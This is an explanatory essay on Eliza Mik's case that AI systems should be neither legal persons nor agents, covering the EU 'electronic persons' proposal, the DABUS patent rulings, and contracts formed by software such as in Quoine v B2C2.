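# Eliza Mik's case against legal personhood for artificial intelligence

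## What would it mean for an AI to be a person or an agent in law?

Eliza Mik, a contract and technology lawyer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should be neither persons nor agents in law. She considers an AI system a tool, like a hammer, and holds that greater intelligence would not change that. In the abstract of *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*, Mik (2025) argues that when companies use software to make contracts, what matters is the program's output, regardless of how it was computed.

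Mik came to the question from commercial practice. According to her faculty profile, CUHK Law's *Prof. Eliza Mik*, she worked in-house for software and telecommunications companies in Australia, Poland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates before becoming an academic, and advised on software licensing, procurement, digital signatures and e-commerce regulation. Her 2007 doctorate from the University of Sydney dealt with the private law of e-commerce and the general problems of automating transactions, a decade before European politicians took up the subject. On 29 November 2019 she presented "AI as a Legal Entity?" at a conference on AI and intellectual property in Singapore. CUHK Law reported that the conference led to a book, and Mik's "AI as a Legal Person?" (2021) is its closing chapter. Kasznar Fekete (2023), in a *Book Review* for a trademark journal, places the chapter's subject within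 intellectual property law, where people were asking whether a machine could be an author or an inventor.

### Legal persons

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights or duties in its own name, and this status is called legal personhood or legal personality. Western legal systems recognise two main sorts of legal person: human beings and organisations such as companies. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, further divides human beings by how much they can do for themselves.

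An adult of sound mind can buy a flat, mortgage it, sue the builder over damp and go to prison for setting fire to it. A baby can also own a flat, at least in many civil-law countries (common-law countries tend to use a trust with the baby as beneficiary), but a guardian must sign and sue on the baby's behalf, and no court will hold the baby responsible for a fire. Kurki calls the adult an active legal person and the baby a passive one. A company can buy a flat, borrow against it and sue, but only through the people who run it. It cannot hold some legal roles, such as spouse or child, as Novelli, Floridi and Sartor point out in *AI as Legal Persons*.

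Lawyers distinguish personhood from legal capacity, the power to change one's own legal position, for example by making a contract. A baby is a legal person but has no such power. The term "legal capacity" can be confusing, because in civil-law codes it often means the ability to hold rights at all, which a newborn has, while disability lawyers use it for the power to decide one's own affairs. Whether a program can conclude a contract depends on the power to decide.

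Moral status is a separate question. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, and courts have often used other criteria to decide who or what is a legal person. American courts before the Civil War treated slaves as property for most purposes. Companies are legal persons, though few people think a company can suffer. So a legislature could make an AI system a legal person without supposing that it feels anything, and proof that it does feel would not by itself make it one. Kurki, following the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, separates intrinsic reasons for personhood (the entity deserves it) from instrumental ones (the arrangement is useful to somebody). The usual case for corporate personhood is instrumental.

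Theorists disagree about what legal personhood consists of. On the traditional account, which Kurki calls the Orthodox View, it is a single status that an entity has or lacks, and theorists dispute whether the test is holding any right or duty, holding both, or having the capacity to hold them. The choice of test can decide a case. In 2014, a New York court rejected a chimpanzee rights claim because chimpanzees cannot bear duties, but babies would fail that test too. Kurki's own Bundle Theory treats personhood as a collection of separable "incidents", including protection of life and liberty, the ability to own property, standing to sue, the power to make contracts, and liability for crimes and other wrongs. An ordinary adult holds all of them, and other entities can hold some. This theory better fits difficult historical cases, such as slaves whom the courts treated as property until they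 were accused of a crime. Kurki admits that it blurs the border between persons and everything else.

If legal personhood is a bundle of incidents rather than a single status, the question for AI is which incidents a system should have, not whether it should be a person. A legislature could, for example, let a program own money and owe compensation while leaving its operator free to delete it. Novelli and colleagues sketch two such packages. An AI system modelled on a child would have protection from harm and certain benefits but could not make contracts on its own. One modelled on a company could make contracts and sue but would have few protections.

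There may be limits to what a legislature can make a legal person. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, whom Kurki quotes, hold that an AI becomes a legal person as soon as some legal authority decides that it is one. Kurki finds this too simple and gives the example of a single sip of coffee taken at 5.35 on a June afternoon. A parliament could pass an act declaring the sip a legal person, but it would be hard to understand what the act meant. Kurki thinks a legal person must at least have interests, so that things can go well or badly for it, and that AI systems only possibly meet this condition.

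### Agents in law

Agency deals with a different problem, which is when one person's act legally counts as another's. Suppose a collector asks a dealer to buy a painting at auction for up to £10,000. The collector is the principal, the dealer is the agent, and the seller is the third party. If the dealer bids £9,000 and wins, the contract of sale is between the collector and the seller, and the dealer is not a party to it. If the dealer bids £15,000 and wins, the seller may still be able to hold the collector to the price, provided the collector gave the seller reason to think the dealer was authorised to bid that much. Otherwise the seller can usually claim against the dealer for professing authority the dealer did not have.

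That last claim is worth something only if a court can order the dealer to pay, which is one reason lawyers have generally assumed that an agent must be a person. But the agent needs little legal capacity. In common-law systems, the collector could send a fifteen-year-old to the auction and be bound by a purchase that the fifteen-year-old could not have made on their own account.

Computer scientists use "agent" to mean a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A thermostat qualifies on the looser definitions, and so does the software that companies now sell as "AI agents", which carries out tasks such as booking flights with little supervision. Unlike the legal definition, this one doesn't require a principal, a grant of authority or a third party. A customer may well have to pay for a flight that such a program books, but that obligation has to come from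 a rule of attribution rather than from the program's label. A rule of attribution determines when an act or output counts as a particular person's.

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, uses "agent" in two senses. In one recital, robots have become more similar to "agents that interact with their environment", which is the computer scientist's sense. A few recitals later, a "human agent" is whoever caused the harm, such as the manufacturer or the user. Neither passage uses the word for someone who acts on another's behalf, as a dealer might for a collector.

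One can also propose legal agency for AI without proposing personhood. Chopra and White, in a book on artificial agents, argue for making such agents legal persons. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, want courts to attribute a machine's conduct through agency, which they think would achieve the practical effects of personhood without its moral implications. Mik accepts neither proposal. Tech & Law Digest's *When AI Signs the Contract* (2026), a summary of her 2020 paper on automated contracts, lists agency among the theories she thinks fail.

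### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

The idea of a machine as a legal person moved beyond law journals on 16 February 2017, when the Parliament adopted that resolution. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, for a proposal on the legal questions that robotics and AI would foreseeably raise over the next 10 to 15 years, but did not itself change any law. In paragraph 59 the Parliament listed six solutions whose implications it wanted the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider". Five of them concern money: compulsory insurance modelled on car insurance; a compensation fund; limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who pay into such a fund; the choice between one general fund and separate funds for each category of robot; and a public register linking each robot to its fund.

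The sixth, and most famous, is "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament added that the status might apply wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently.

The European Parliament's resolution is more tentative than its reputation suggests. It asked the Commission to consider electronic personality for robots in the long run, whereas TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), for instance, told readers that the Parliament's report had said robots should receive it. Paragraph 56 of the resolution notes that for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". The Parliament was also thinking of machines with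 bodies, since the features of a "smart robot" that it wanted the Commission to take into account included "at least a minor physical support", which is a poor fit for today's software agents.

The Parliament wanted to solve a problem of compensation. As it described the law, the existing rules work when a victim can trace the harm to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it. The product liability directive of 1985 adds a claim against the manufacturer, but the victim has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. A robot that keeps learning from its own experience after it leaves the factory may cause harm that nobody foresaw and that no manufacturing defect explains. The Parliament feared that the victim would then be unable to identify who has to pay. It saw a similar failure in contract law, declaring that machines that choose their counterparts,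 negotiate terms and conclude contracts "make the traditional rules inapplicable", a claim that Mik denies.

The gap in liability looks narrower on a second reading of the resolution. The Parliament acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could face strict liability (liability without fault), and that a victim would then need to prove only the damage and a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. The victim would not have to show that anyone foresaw the harm, so lawmakers who worried about unpredictable robots could simply have extended strict liability.

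Making robots electronic persons also seems unlikely to have helped victims much. A robot can pay only if it owns something. If its money comes from an insurer, or from a fund that manufacturers and owners pay into, the Parliament's other five options already provide that money, along with a register showing the victim where to claim. The sixth option, personhood, would let the victim sue the robot without first working out which human was at fault. But a fund that pays on proof of damage would achieve nearly the same result, and nobody would have to decide what else an electronic person may own, sign or refuse.

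Opponents rallied around an open letter to the European Commission by Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois and sat on the ethics committee of France's national research centre. The Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics, and Nevejans (2018) feared that it might include legal personality for autonomous robots. The letter went out in spring 2018 with about 150 signatures from experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics. By 8 June it had 257, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by one of the signatories.

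*Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy 2018) quotes the signatories as calling an electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought the Parliament's picture of robots came from science fiction and sensational press announcements, and they rejected its premise that nobody could hold humans liable for what a self-learning machine does. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person would serve as a model. Robots with the same legal personhood as humans would acquire human rights, an argument that the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran found reasonable, mentioning dignity, remuneration and citizenship. The signatories thought the company model would fail too, because it requires human beings to represent and direct the legal person, and a robot has none behind it.

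The argument about human rights is the weaker of these. It assumes that legal personhood always brings the same full set of rights and duties, but Kurki notes that companies are legal persons throughout Europe although European human rights doctrine does not typically treat them as holders of human rights. A legislature could likewise make robots liable for compensation and give them almost no rights. The point about companies is better. A company can keep promises and answer for wrongs because people inside it read the letters, move the money and fear the consequences. One could appoint people to do this for a robot, but the victim would then be dealing with humans again, and there would be little reason to make the robot a person.

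The signatory who wrote for the RENFORCE Blog had further doubts after a seminar at Utrecht University, where one speaker questioned whether the EU had the power to create a new kind of person, since the matter belongs to civil law. The signatory also criticises the Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". Somebody has to build the robot, which is an external influence, and if following rules counts as taking decisions, then the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off, takes decisions too.

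EU law has not adopted the status of electronic person. Novelli and colleagues find that the Union's interlocking rules on data privacy, liability and cybersecurity now tend to work against any such status. It is hard to tell how much the open letter contributed to this outcome, because the Parliament had already deferred the idea to the long run and listed it after five measures that required no new kind of person.

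## Why does Mik think AI should not be a legal person?

Mik's argument starts from the way legislators and courts have granted personhood in the past. Mezei (2022), in a review of *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, the book that contains her chapter, quotes her as writing that the grant "has never been premised on the existence of autonomy, creativity, consciousness, or intelligence". A computer could therefore become vastly more intelligent, and produce superb art and important inventions, without giving lawyers any more reason to treat it as a person. "AIs are tools which are no different from hammers," she concludes. One can set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

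1. Legislators and courts have never granted legal personhood to anything because it was autonomous, creative, conscious or intelligent.
2. If an attribute has never been a ground for personhood, having much more of it is not a ground either.
3. What sets advanced AI systems apart from ordinary tools is that they have more of these attributes.
4. Conclusion: however far AI systems advance, they remain tools in law and should not be persons.

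Mik states outright the historical premise and the claim that AIs are tools. The two premises in between are a reconstruction of how she gets from the first to the second.

History mostly supports her view. Newborn babies are legal persons even though they aren't creative, and so are companies, which aren't conscious. American slaves had all four attributes, but courts treated them as property. Until the late nineteenth century, English law gave husbands control of most of their wives' property, regardless of how intelligent the wives were.

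Mental ability has mattered to legal personhood, though. In the New York case, the court denied the chimpanzee personhood because it could not bear duties, and chimpanzees cannot bear duties largely because they cannot understand them. Mik's statement is consistent with this case only because it concerns the reasons for granting personhood, and the court was refusing it. Intelligence also affects what a legal person may do. An adult with advanced dementia remains a legal person but may lose the power to make contracts. Kurki's Bundle Theory treats that power as an incident of personhood, so on this theory intelligence has long been relevant to at least one incident.

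Past practice doesn't settle what a legislature should do. It could decide that consciousness matters to legal personhood. If an AI system could suffer, the lack of a precedent would be a poor reason to ignore its suffering.

### Autonomy and the ability to create

Arguments for machine personhood in intellectual property law tend to start from something a machine has made. In *Intellectual property law*, another review of the book, Kozlova (2021) reports that Mik compares autonomy with the ability to create and argues that one does not follow from the other. Kozlova adds that Mik denies that a work's originality, novelty or creative character is a reason to make its source a legal person.

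Many things have only one of these abilities. A kaleidoscope produces patterns nobody has seen before, but only when somebody turns it. A burglar alarm can go off by itself, but it doesn't create anything.

The distinction matters in patent law because an examiner judges an invention by comparing it with what people already knew. That comparison can establish that the invention is new and not obvious, but not who devised it, so even a brilliant output doesn't show that its source is legally an inventor. To find the inventor, the examiner has to look at how the invention came about and what the statute means by "inventor".

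In copyright it is harder to separate the work from its author. EU courts treat a work as original only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, so a picture that no human shaped may not be legally original even if it is original in the everyday sense. Under section 9(3) of the British Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Mezei reports that Andres Guadamuz, in another chapter of the book, recommends this rule for AI output. It gives the work an author without anyone having to decide whether the computer was creative.

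Mik returned to machine creativity in a July 2021 talk, which CUHK Law lists as "The Legal Implications (if any) of Creative Adversarial Networks". These networks are image generators trained to depart from established styles of art.

### The DABUS patent applications

Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, raised the question with patent offices around the world by filing applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The applications covered a flashing emergency light and a food container with a fractal surface. DABUS stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", which includes two of Mik's four attributes. Thaler wanted the patents for himself, as the owner of the machine, and did not ask for DABUS to own anything.

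The case illustrates Mik's distinction well because there was little argument about what DABUS had done. *Defining a Person* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes it as agreed that the inventions came about mainly through DABUS. The dispute was over whether that made it an inventor.

In 2021, countries differed on whether DABUS, an AI system, could be an inventor. South Africa granted a patent, though its patent office does not examine whether an invention is new. In July, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia accepted DABUS as an inventor, reasoning that the word "inventor", like "lawnmower" or "dishwasher", can refer to a thing as easily as to a person. Courts in the United States and England refused to accept it that September.

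Beach read the statute as allowing a machine to be the inventor while Thaler owned the patent, much as the owner of an apple tree owns the apples. This did not make DABUS a legal person, so even the court decision that went furthest in Thaler's favour does not support AI personhood. A court could accept machine inventors and still agree with Mik that machines are not persons.

Five judges of the Full Federal Court unanimously reversed the Australian ruling in April 2022, less than nine months after it was made, and the High Court later declined to hear an appeal. *Redefining Rights*, a student article in favour of AI personhood, summarises the law after the reversal as requiring inventors to be natural persons, meaning human beings. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reached the same result in August 2022 in Thaler v. Vidal. The American Patent Act describes an inventor as an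 "individual", and *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors* (2024) explains that the judges took this to mean a natural person. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler, in December 2023.

Igbokwe's *Human to machine innovation* (2024) concludes from the British and American decisions that a machine-made invention can be eligible for a patent, but that the machine cannot be its inventor. Saez's study of the DABUS litigation finds that inventorship still requires human or legal personhood. That remains the general position in 2026, although South Africa's patent is an exception. In November 2025, the US patent office issued guidance that classes AI systems with laboratory equipment and other instruments that human inventors use, which is close to Mik's own comparison.

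These rulings fit what Mik wrote in 2021. The judges based their decisions on the wording of their patent statutes, and DABUS's supposed abilities made no difference. But they were interpreting the statutes, and the UK Supreme Court expressly left aside whether the law should change.

The hammer comparison also fits the case less well than the outcome suggests. When a carpenter builds a table with a hammer, the carpenter is clearly the builder. But on Thaler's account, no human devised the container or the light, so if DABUS is not the inventor, nobody is, and nobody can have the patent. Courts can sometimes avoid this result by finding a human who contributed enough to count as the inventor. In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor, with a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention.

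Otherwise the invention is free for everyone to use, but the lack of an inventor may do little harm. Patents exist partly to encourage people to invent, and that reason doesn't apply to a program, though it might apply to the company that pays for it. In a chapter of the same book, Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer argue that exclusive rights have no theoretical justification for most AI applications.

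### If intelligence is irrelevant, so is the lack of it

Mik's historical premise removes a popular argument for AI personhood and a popular argument against it. If babies can be persons without being intelligent, and companies without being conscious, then an AI system's lack of intelligence or consciousness is no obstacle. The reason a hammer is not a person is that nobody would gain anything if it were, not that it lacks intelligence.

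Mik's conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that personhood for AI systems would serve no purpose that existing rules don't already serve. The argument works with this premise, but someone could refute the premise by finding such a purpose.

Mik's best reply is probably that anyone proposing a new kind of legal person must explain its purpose. The usual argument for corporate personhood does so, and supporters of AI personhood would have to do the same. *Property/Personhood and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, supports this reply. It treats personhood as a choice that legal systems make, and argues that being able to confer it is not reason enough to do so. Gervais and Nay's agency proposal also helps her case, although she rejects it, because if attribution can serve the practical purposes of personhood, there is little reason to grant personhood as well.

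Mik has made much of this case herself in relation to contracts. In the abstract of her 2025 chapter, she describes theorists who try to "preserve" contracts formed by sophisticated programs by crediting the program with an artificial intention and, "in extreme scenarios", by advocating its personhood. She thinks these contracts were never in danger. In her view, the theorists confuse technical terms, disregard long-standing commercial practice and misunderstand the role of mental states in forming a contract. In the abstract of a talk at CUHK, she also sees no need to abandon established principles just because computers are faster than a brain or can process more factors than a human trader.

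This is also the closest Mik comes to answering the European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons, although she does not name it in either abstract. It answers the Parliament's concern about contract law, but it doesn't help a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot, who has no contract with anyone. To address the proposal's treatment of such accidents, Mik would need an argument from outside contract law, such as the one for strict liability.

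The premise about purpose also makes it harder to say that no increase in intelligence could ever matter, because what a thing can do affects whether there is any point in making it a person. There would be no point in opening a bank account for a hammer. But suppose an AI system could run a business for years without human help. Its customers might want a defendant that would still exist and have money after the operator went bankrupt. Lawmakers might have better ways to protect them, but the system's intelligence would still matter indirectly, because it could make personhood useful.

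### Mik's doubts about language models

Mik also thinks people overrate current AI. In *Caveat Lector*, Mik (2024) warns lawyers about large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and advises anyone who relies on their output to verify every sentence.

Mik's main argument is that language models don't understand what words mean. A model that has learned only from text may have processed the word "apple" millions of times, but it has nothing to connect the word to because it has never encountered an apple. The problem is worse for legal terms. To understand "indemnity", roughly a promise to cover someone's loss, a model would need to understand loss and liability, and eventually that actions in the physical world have consequences. Mik thinks a model's apparent legal knowledge is a record of which words commonly occur together. If its training text often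 stated that contracts require *mens rea*, the guilty mind of criminal law, the model would probably repeat the mistake. She argues that larger models would make better predictions but would still be "word calculators".

In the abstract of *Contractual Deepfakes*, a January 2026 paper on whether language models can generate contracts, Mik (2026) again wrote that these models cannot reason. She warned that the contracts they produce may look plausible but turn out to be full of inconsistent provisions, or to be enforceable but unsuitable for the deal.

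Mik's doubts about language models do not support her argument against personhood. She holds that even a superior computer intelligence would be a tool, so it makes no difference to that argument whether a model understands apples. Someone who thinks she underrates language models can still accept her legal argument. Her doubts could matter only to the question of purpose, since giving contractual powers to a program that could not produce a sensible contract would be of little use.

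The separation helps her case, because her predictions about reasoning have not held up well. In 2024 she wrote that deep-learning models still could not do tasks that require reasoning, and she expected that scaling would not change this. By late 2026 language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers also train leading models on images and on tasks with checkable answers, so an argument about systems confined to text no longer fits them well.

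One can still say that the models do all this without understanding anything. Mik anticipated that her opponents would point out that planes fly without imitating birds. She replied that planes undoubtedly fly, whereas it is questionable whether language models can use language. That reply was more convincing in 2024. If a model can do the work, its supposed lack of understanding does little to help a client predict where the work will go wrong.

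Research on contracts gives her doubts more support. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested how well people and models could predict clauses hidden from written agreements. On one question, people did much better than the models, presumably because the models gave too much weight to the section on product prices. The models also had to predict the hidden clause without seeing the rest of the contract, and the results suggested that general expectations can be enough when a deal follows industry norms. This fits Mik's description of models as reproducing dominant patterns, although an experienced lawyer would also expect an ordinary deal to have ordinary terms.

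Mik's objection to bar exam results applies here too. She pointed out that answering multiple-choice questions about contract law differs from applying the law to a particular transaction, and the researchers checked whether their models were merely good at multiple choice. Commercial lawyers do messier work than answering such questions. *Artificial Incompetence?* (2026), a student note on AI's shortcomings in drafting and negotiation, grew out of an internship in buying data-centre space. The intern reviewed suppliers' edits, flagged terms that were unusual or bad for the company, and suggested changes. To do this well, a model must know both what the company needs and what such contracts normally contain. Mik's advice to check the output is still sensible for such work, since one bad clause can cost a client more than the model saved.

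## If software is not an agent, who is bound by the contracts it makes?

A contract rests on an agreement, which most people picture as two people meaning the same thing at the same time. Trading software doesn't fit that picture, because a program can place an order while its owner is asleep, and the program itself intends nothing. Some lawyers conclude that there is no contract. Others, like the theorists Mik criticises, attribute an intention to the program or even treat it as a legal person.

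These ideas are decades old. In 1996, Allen and Widdison wrote in *Can Computers Make Contracts?* about machines that learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. More recently, Linarelli argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Contract Formation* that an AI could take part in making a contract, in a philosophical or psychological sense, only if it could act with intention and the intention caused the act. A South African article, *Electronic Persons in Contracts*, puts "sophisticated" systems outside the usual rules of ownership and attribution and treats them as active participants in the deal.

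Mik thinks both camps are addressing problems that do not exist, and she subtitled her 2020 paper, *From Automation to Autonomy*, "Some Non-existent Problems in Contract Law". In the abstract of her 2025 chapter, she complains that every couple of years legal scholarship "recycles" the theory that contracts made by programs are invalid because programs have no mental states.

### From the output to the operator

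Mik's answer starts from the objective theory of contract, under which courts judge agreement by what each party's words and conduct would reasonably convey to the other. A seller who writes "I accept" while privately hoping the deal falls through has still accepted. On this theory, a shop that connects a pricing program to its website and invites orders has shown that it will sell at the prices the program quotes, even if nobody there considers each sale.

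In *Contracts Formed by Software*, Vincent Ooi, a Singapore law lecturer, argues that when software chooses the terms itself, its users may not know them, so one cannot infer an objective intention to be bound by them. He would extend the theory of objective intention so that parties can agree in advance to accept any contract their software makes within preset limits.

Courts probably do not need the extension. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in. The owner does not have to be present. In 2007 the English High Court held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued using criteria they had agreed beforehand, even though they did not know about each policy when the software issued it.

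Mik also argues that only the output matters. According to the abstract of her *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (2023), the common law of contract "generally disregards the manner the parties' statements come into existence". A customer who sees a price on a screen can't tell whether a clerk typed it or a neural network estimated it. If the shop could disown the price by proving that a neural network produced it, customers would have to investigate a seller's software before relying on anything it displayed. Mik warns that this would cause considerable uncertainty.

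She makes this claim chiefly for the common law. It may need further argument in legal systems that give more weight to what the parties actually intended. Even in the common law, old principles can take a lot of explaining. Earlier editions of a textbook on contract formation predicted that online contracts would soon need no chapter of their own. In her chapter for the third edition, *Contracts Formed Online and ‘by’ Computers*, Mik (2023) admits that this prediction was largely wrong.

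The objective theory explains what a message means, but not whose message it is. Mik attributes it to the operator. Tech & Law Digest, summarising the 2020 paper, notes that she distinguishes the operator from the user, presumably the person dealing with the program from the other side. She criticises agency theories, as well as separation theories, which presumably detach the program's decisions from the operator's, and anthropomorphization theories, which treat the program as if it were human.

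It makes practical sense to bind the operator, who decides to use the program, profits from it, and can cap what it spends. Ooi objects that treating software as a mere tool is too harsh, because it binds people to every malfunction. But on Mik's account, as Tech & Law Digest summarises it, the operator can still rely on existing defences, such as apparent mistake and lack of contractual intention. For example, a buyer would struggle to enforce an offer headed "system test, please ignore".

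Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, reaches much the same view about programs that make contractual decisions without direct human involvement. Zhai concludes that no special legal regime is needed for the programs' legal status, the validity of the contracts, or the programs' unexpected outputs.

### A 1,000-dollar camera for 10 dollars

Suppose a shop sells a camera for $1,000. One night its pricing program lists the camera at $10. A collector has set a purchasing program to buy that model whenever the price falls below $800, and the program orders one within a second. The shop's program confirms the order.

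The parties are the shop and the collector. The programs can't be parties because they aren't legal persons, and the companies that wrote them aren't parties because they never offered to buy or sell a camera. There also appears to be a contract. Even if the listed price is only an invitation to make an offer, as the law often treats it, the collector's order is the offer and the shop's confirmation accepts it. If the contract stands, the shop loses $990, or $99,000 if the collector's program bought a hundred cameras.

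The shop's best hope is the law of mistake. A business that carelessly quotes a low price normally has to honour it, but in Singapore a contract is void if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price. If the first party did not know but ought to have known, and also behaved unconscionably, a court can set the contract aside. English courts doubt that this second rule exists.

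In a similar case in Singapore in 2003, a website listed a S$3,854 laser printer at S$66, and a group of buyers ordered hundreds. The courts found that the buyers had realised the price was a mistake, and held the contracts void. But those buyers placed their orders themselves, whereas our collector was asleep and the purchasing program has no knowledge, so neither could have realised the price was a mistake.

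Kelvin Low and Mik (2019), in *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess*, considered the printer case with the roles reversed. If courts look only at what the buyer actually knew when the contract was made, then anyone who buys through a program is immune from the doctrine of mistake, however absurd the price. Low and Mik think this "cannot be correct". They would ask what the parties would have known if they had made the deal in person. The collector would have noticed that a $1,000 camera cost $10, so the shop would not have to sell. In their view, people who automate their contracts give up the right to know when each one is formed, but they are still subject to the law of mistake.

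### Quoine v B2C2

Low and Mik were commenting on a trial judgment that went to appeal the same year, leading to the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, which are standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market liquid. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin, and the old ones ran out over six days.

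With so few orders left, Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the exchange supplied too little data. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

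Four of the five judges held that Quoine had no right to cancel. The contracts were valid and were directly between B2C2 and the two customers, although nobody had known in advance that the programs would make them or on what terms. This matches Mik's account of who is bound. Mik also argues that Quoine must have been the traders' agent in matching their orders, so she evidently doesn't object to agency when the supposed agent is a company. The judges rejected that argument and compared the exchange to a messaging app, whose owner doesn't become an agent when two users make a deal on it.

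The majority disagreed with her about mistake. It called the imagined meeting "wholly artificial", because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a final chance to review the terms. It instead examined Boonen's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades, asking whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The majority answered no, because the trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect his firm if something unexpected happened.

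Low and Mik had objected that no programmer can know of a mistake that has not yet happened. The majority replied that a programmer only has to foresee the type of mistake, and that anything the programmer or operator learns before the contract is made also counts. This answers part of the objection, but a mistaken party still has a great deal to prove.

Under the majority's test, the outcome in the camera example would depend on the collector's reasons. If $800 was just the collector's budget, the shop would probably have to hand over the camera for $10. If the collector had written the program to hunt for misplaced decimal points, or had noticed the error at noon and let the program keep buying until one, the shop could probably get out of the contract. Low and Mik's test would let the shop out in all three cases, because anyone present would have spotted the error.

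The shop might face another obstacle. The majority held that the two customers in *Quoine* had made no mistake about a term of the contract, since both sides' programs had worked as designed. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not fail. Unlike a clerk who types 10 instead of 1,000, a pricing program that matches a rival's faulty listing as designed has arguably not produced a mistake about the price. The shop might then be bound at common law even if the collector knew what had happened.

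Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. This was easy to answer because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades unless doing so would harm rights that an innocent third party had since acquired.

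The majority has a point that traders can't safely rely on prices in a volatile market if a court can undo an automated trade whenever the price looks absurd the next morning. But its method depends on both programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so that a court can trace a price back to somebody's decision. When a language model negotiates a price, there may be no programmer who chose that price or considered when the other side might accept it. Low and Mik's test works better in such cases because it doesn't require a programmer.

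It shows that Mik's slogan about outputs has limits. A court can ignore how a program produced its messages when deciding whether there is an agreement, but to decide whether one side took advantage of a mistake, it has to ask what somebody knew or would have known, which the output alone doesn't show.

### "Electronic agents" in American law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 American model law that 49 states have adopted, addresses contract formation. Under Section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. According to the official comment, quoted in Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?*, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". The human who deploys the program supplies the intention, so the software does not need to have any.

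The drafters did not make the program an agent in law, although the name "electronic agent" suggests the theory that Mik rejects. Their comment on the definition describes the program as a tool of the person who uses it. Canadian drafters argued over the same point. One of them, in a recollection published by the University of Ottawa, describes persuading the group advising on Ontario's statute to accept the term "electronic agent", but then failing to convince it that such agents should be treated as more than instruments.

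Quoting Allen and Widdison on machines that learn, the American drafters did suggest that courts might one day interpret the definition in light of new capabilities. Mik would presumably see no reason for courts to do so.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more limited than the state laws. It prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It therefore relies on a rule of attribution that it does not supply. The uniform act gives individuals some protection against errors they make when dealing with a company's program, and leaves most other errors, including our shop's, to the general law of mistake.

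### Can a program's words mean anything?

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, argues that the objective theory leads to an absurd result. In his example, one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another agrees, with nobody behind either model. An onlooker would see a deal, so under a theory based only on appearances, courts would enforce it.

Toomey thinks enforcement would be pointless. Words may mean nothing unless somebody is trying to communicate, and if clouds happened to form the letters of a promise, nobody would have promised anything. The usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on a promise, also all refer to the minds of persons. He concludes that the objective theory is really a rule of evidence. Courts look at outward signs because people lie about what they privately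 meant, but they are trying to enforce genuine agreement.

Mik agrees with Toomey that language models do not understand words, but she can still resist his conclusion. On her account, the program doesn't have to mean anything, because a contract depends on how the recipient would reasonably read a message from the operator. Neither a cloud nor Toomey's two models have an operator, so her account wouldn't produce a contract for the widgets either. His example works against a theory that considers only how a message appears, but hers also considers whom the message comes from.

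Toomey also accepts that two people can agree to be bound by a model's output. This would cover traders who have joined the same automated exchange. It fits the camera sale less well, because the shop and the collector had no earlier agreement about their programs.

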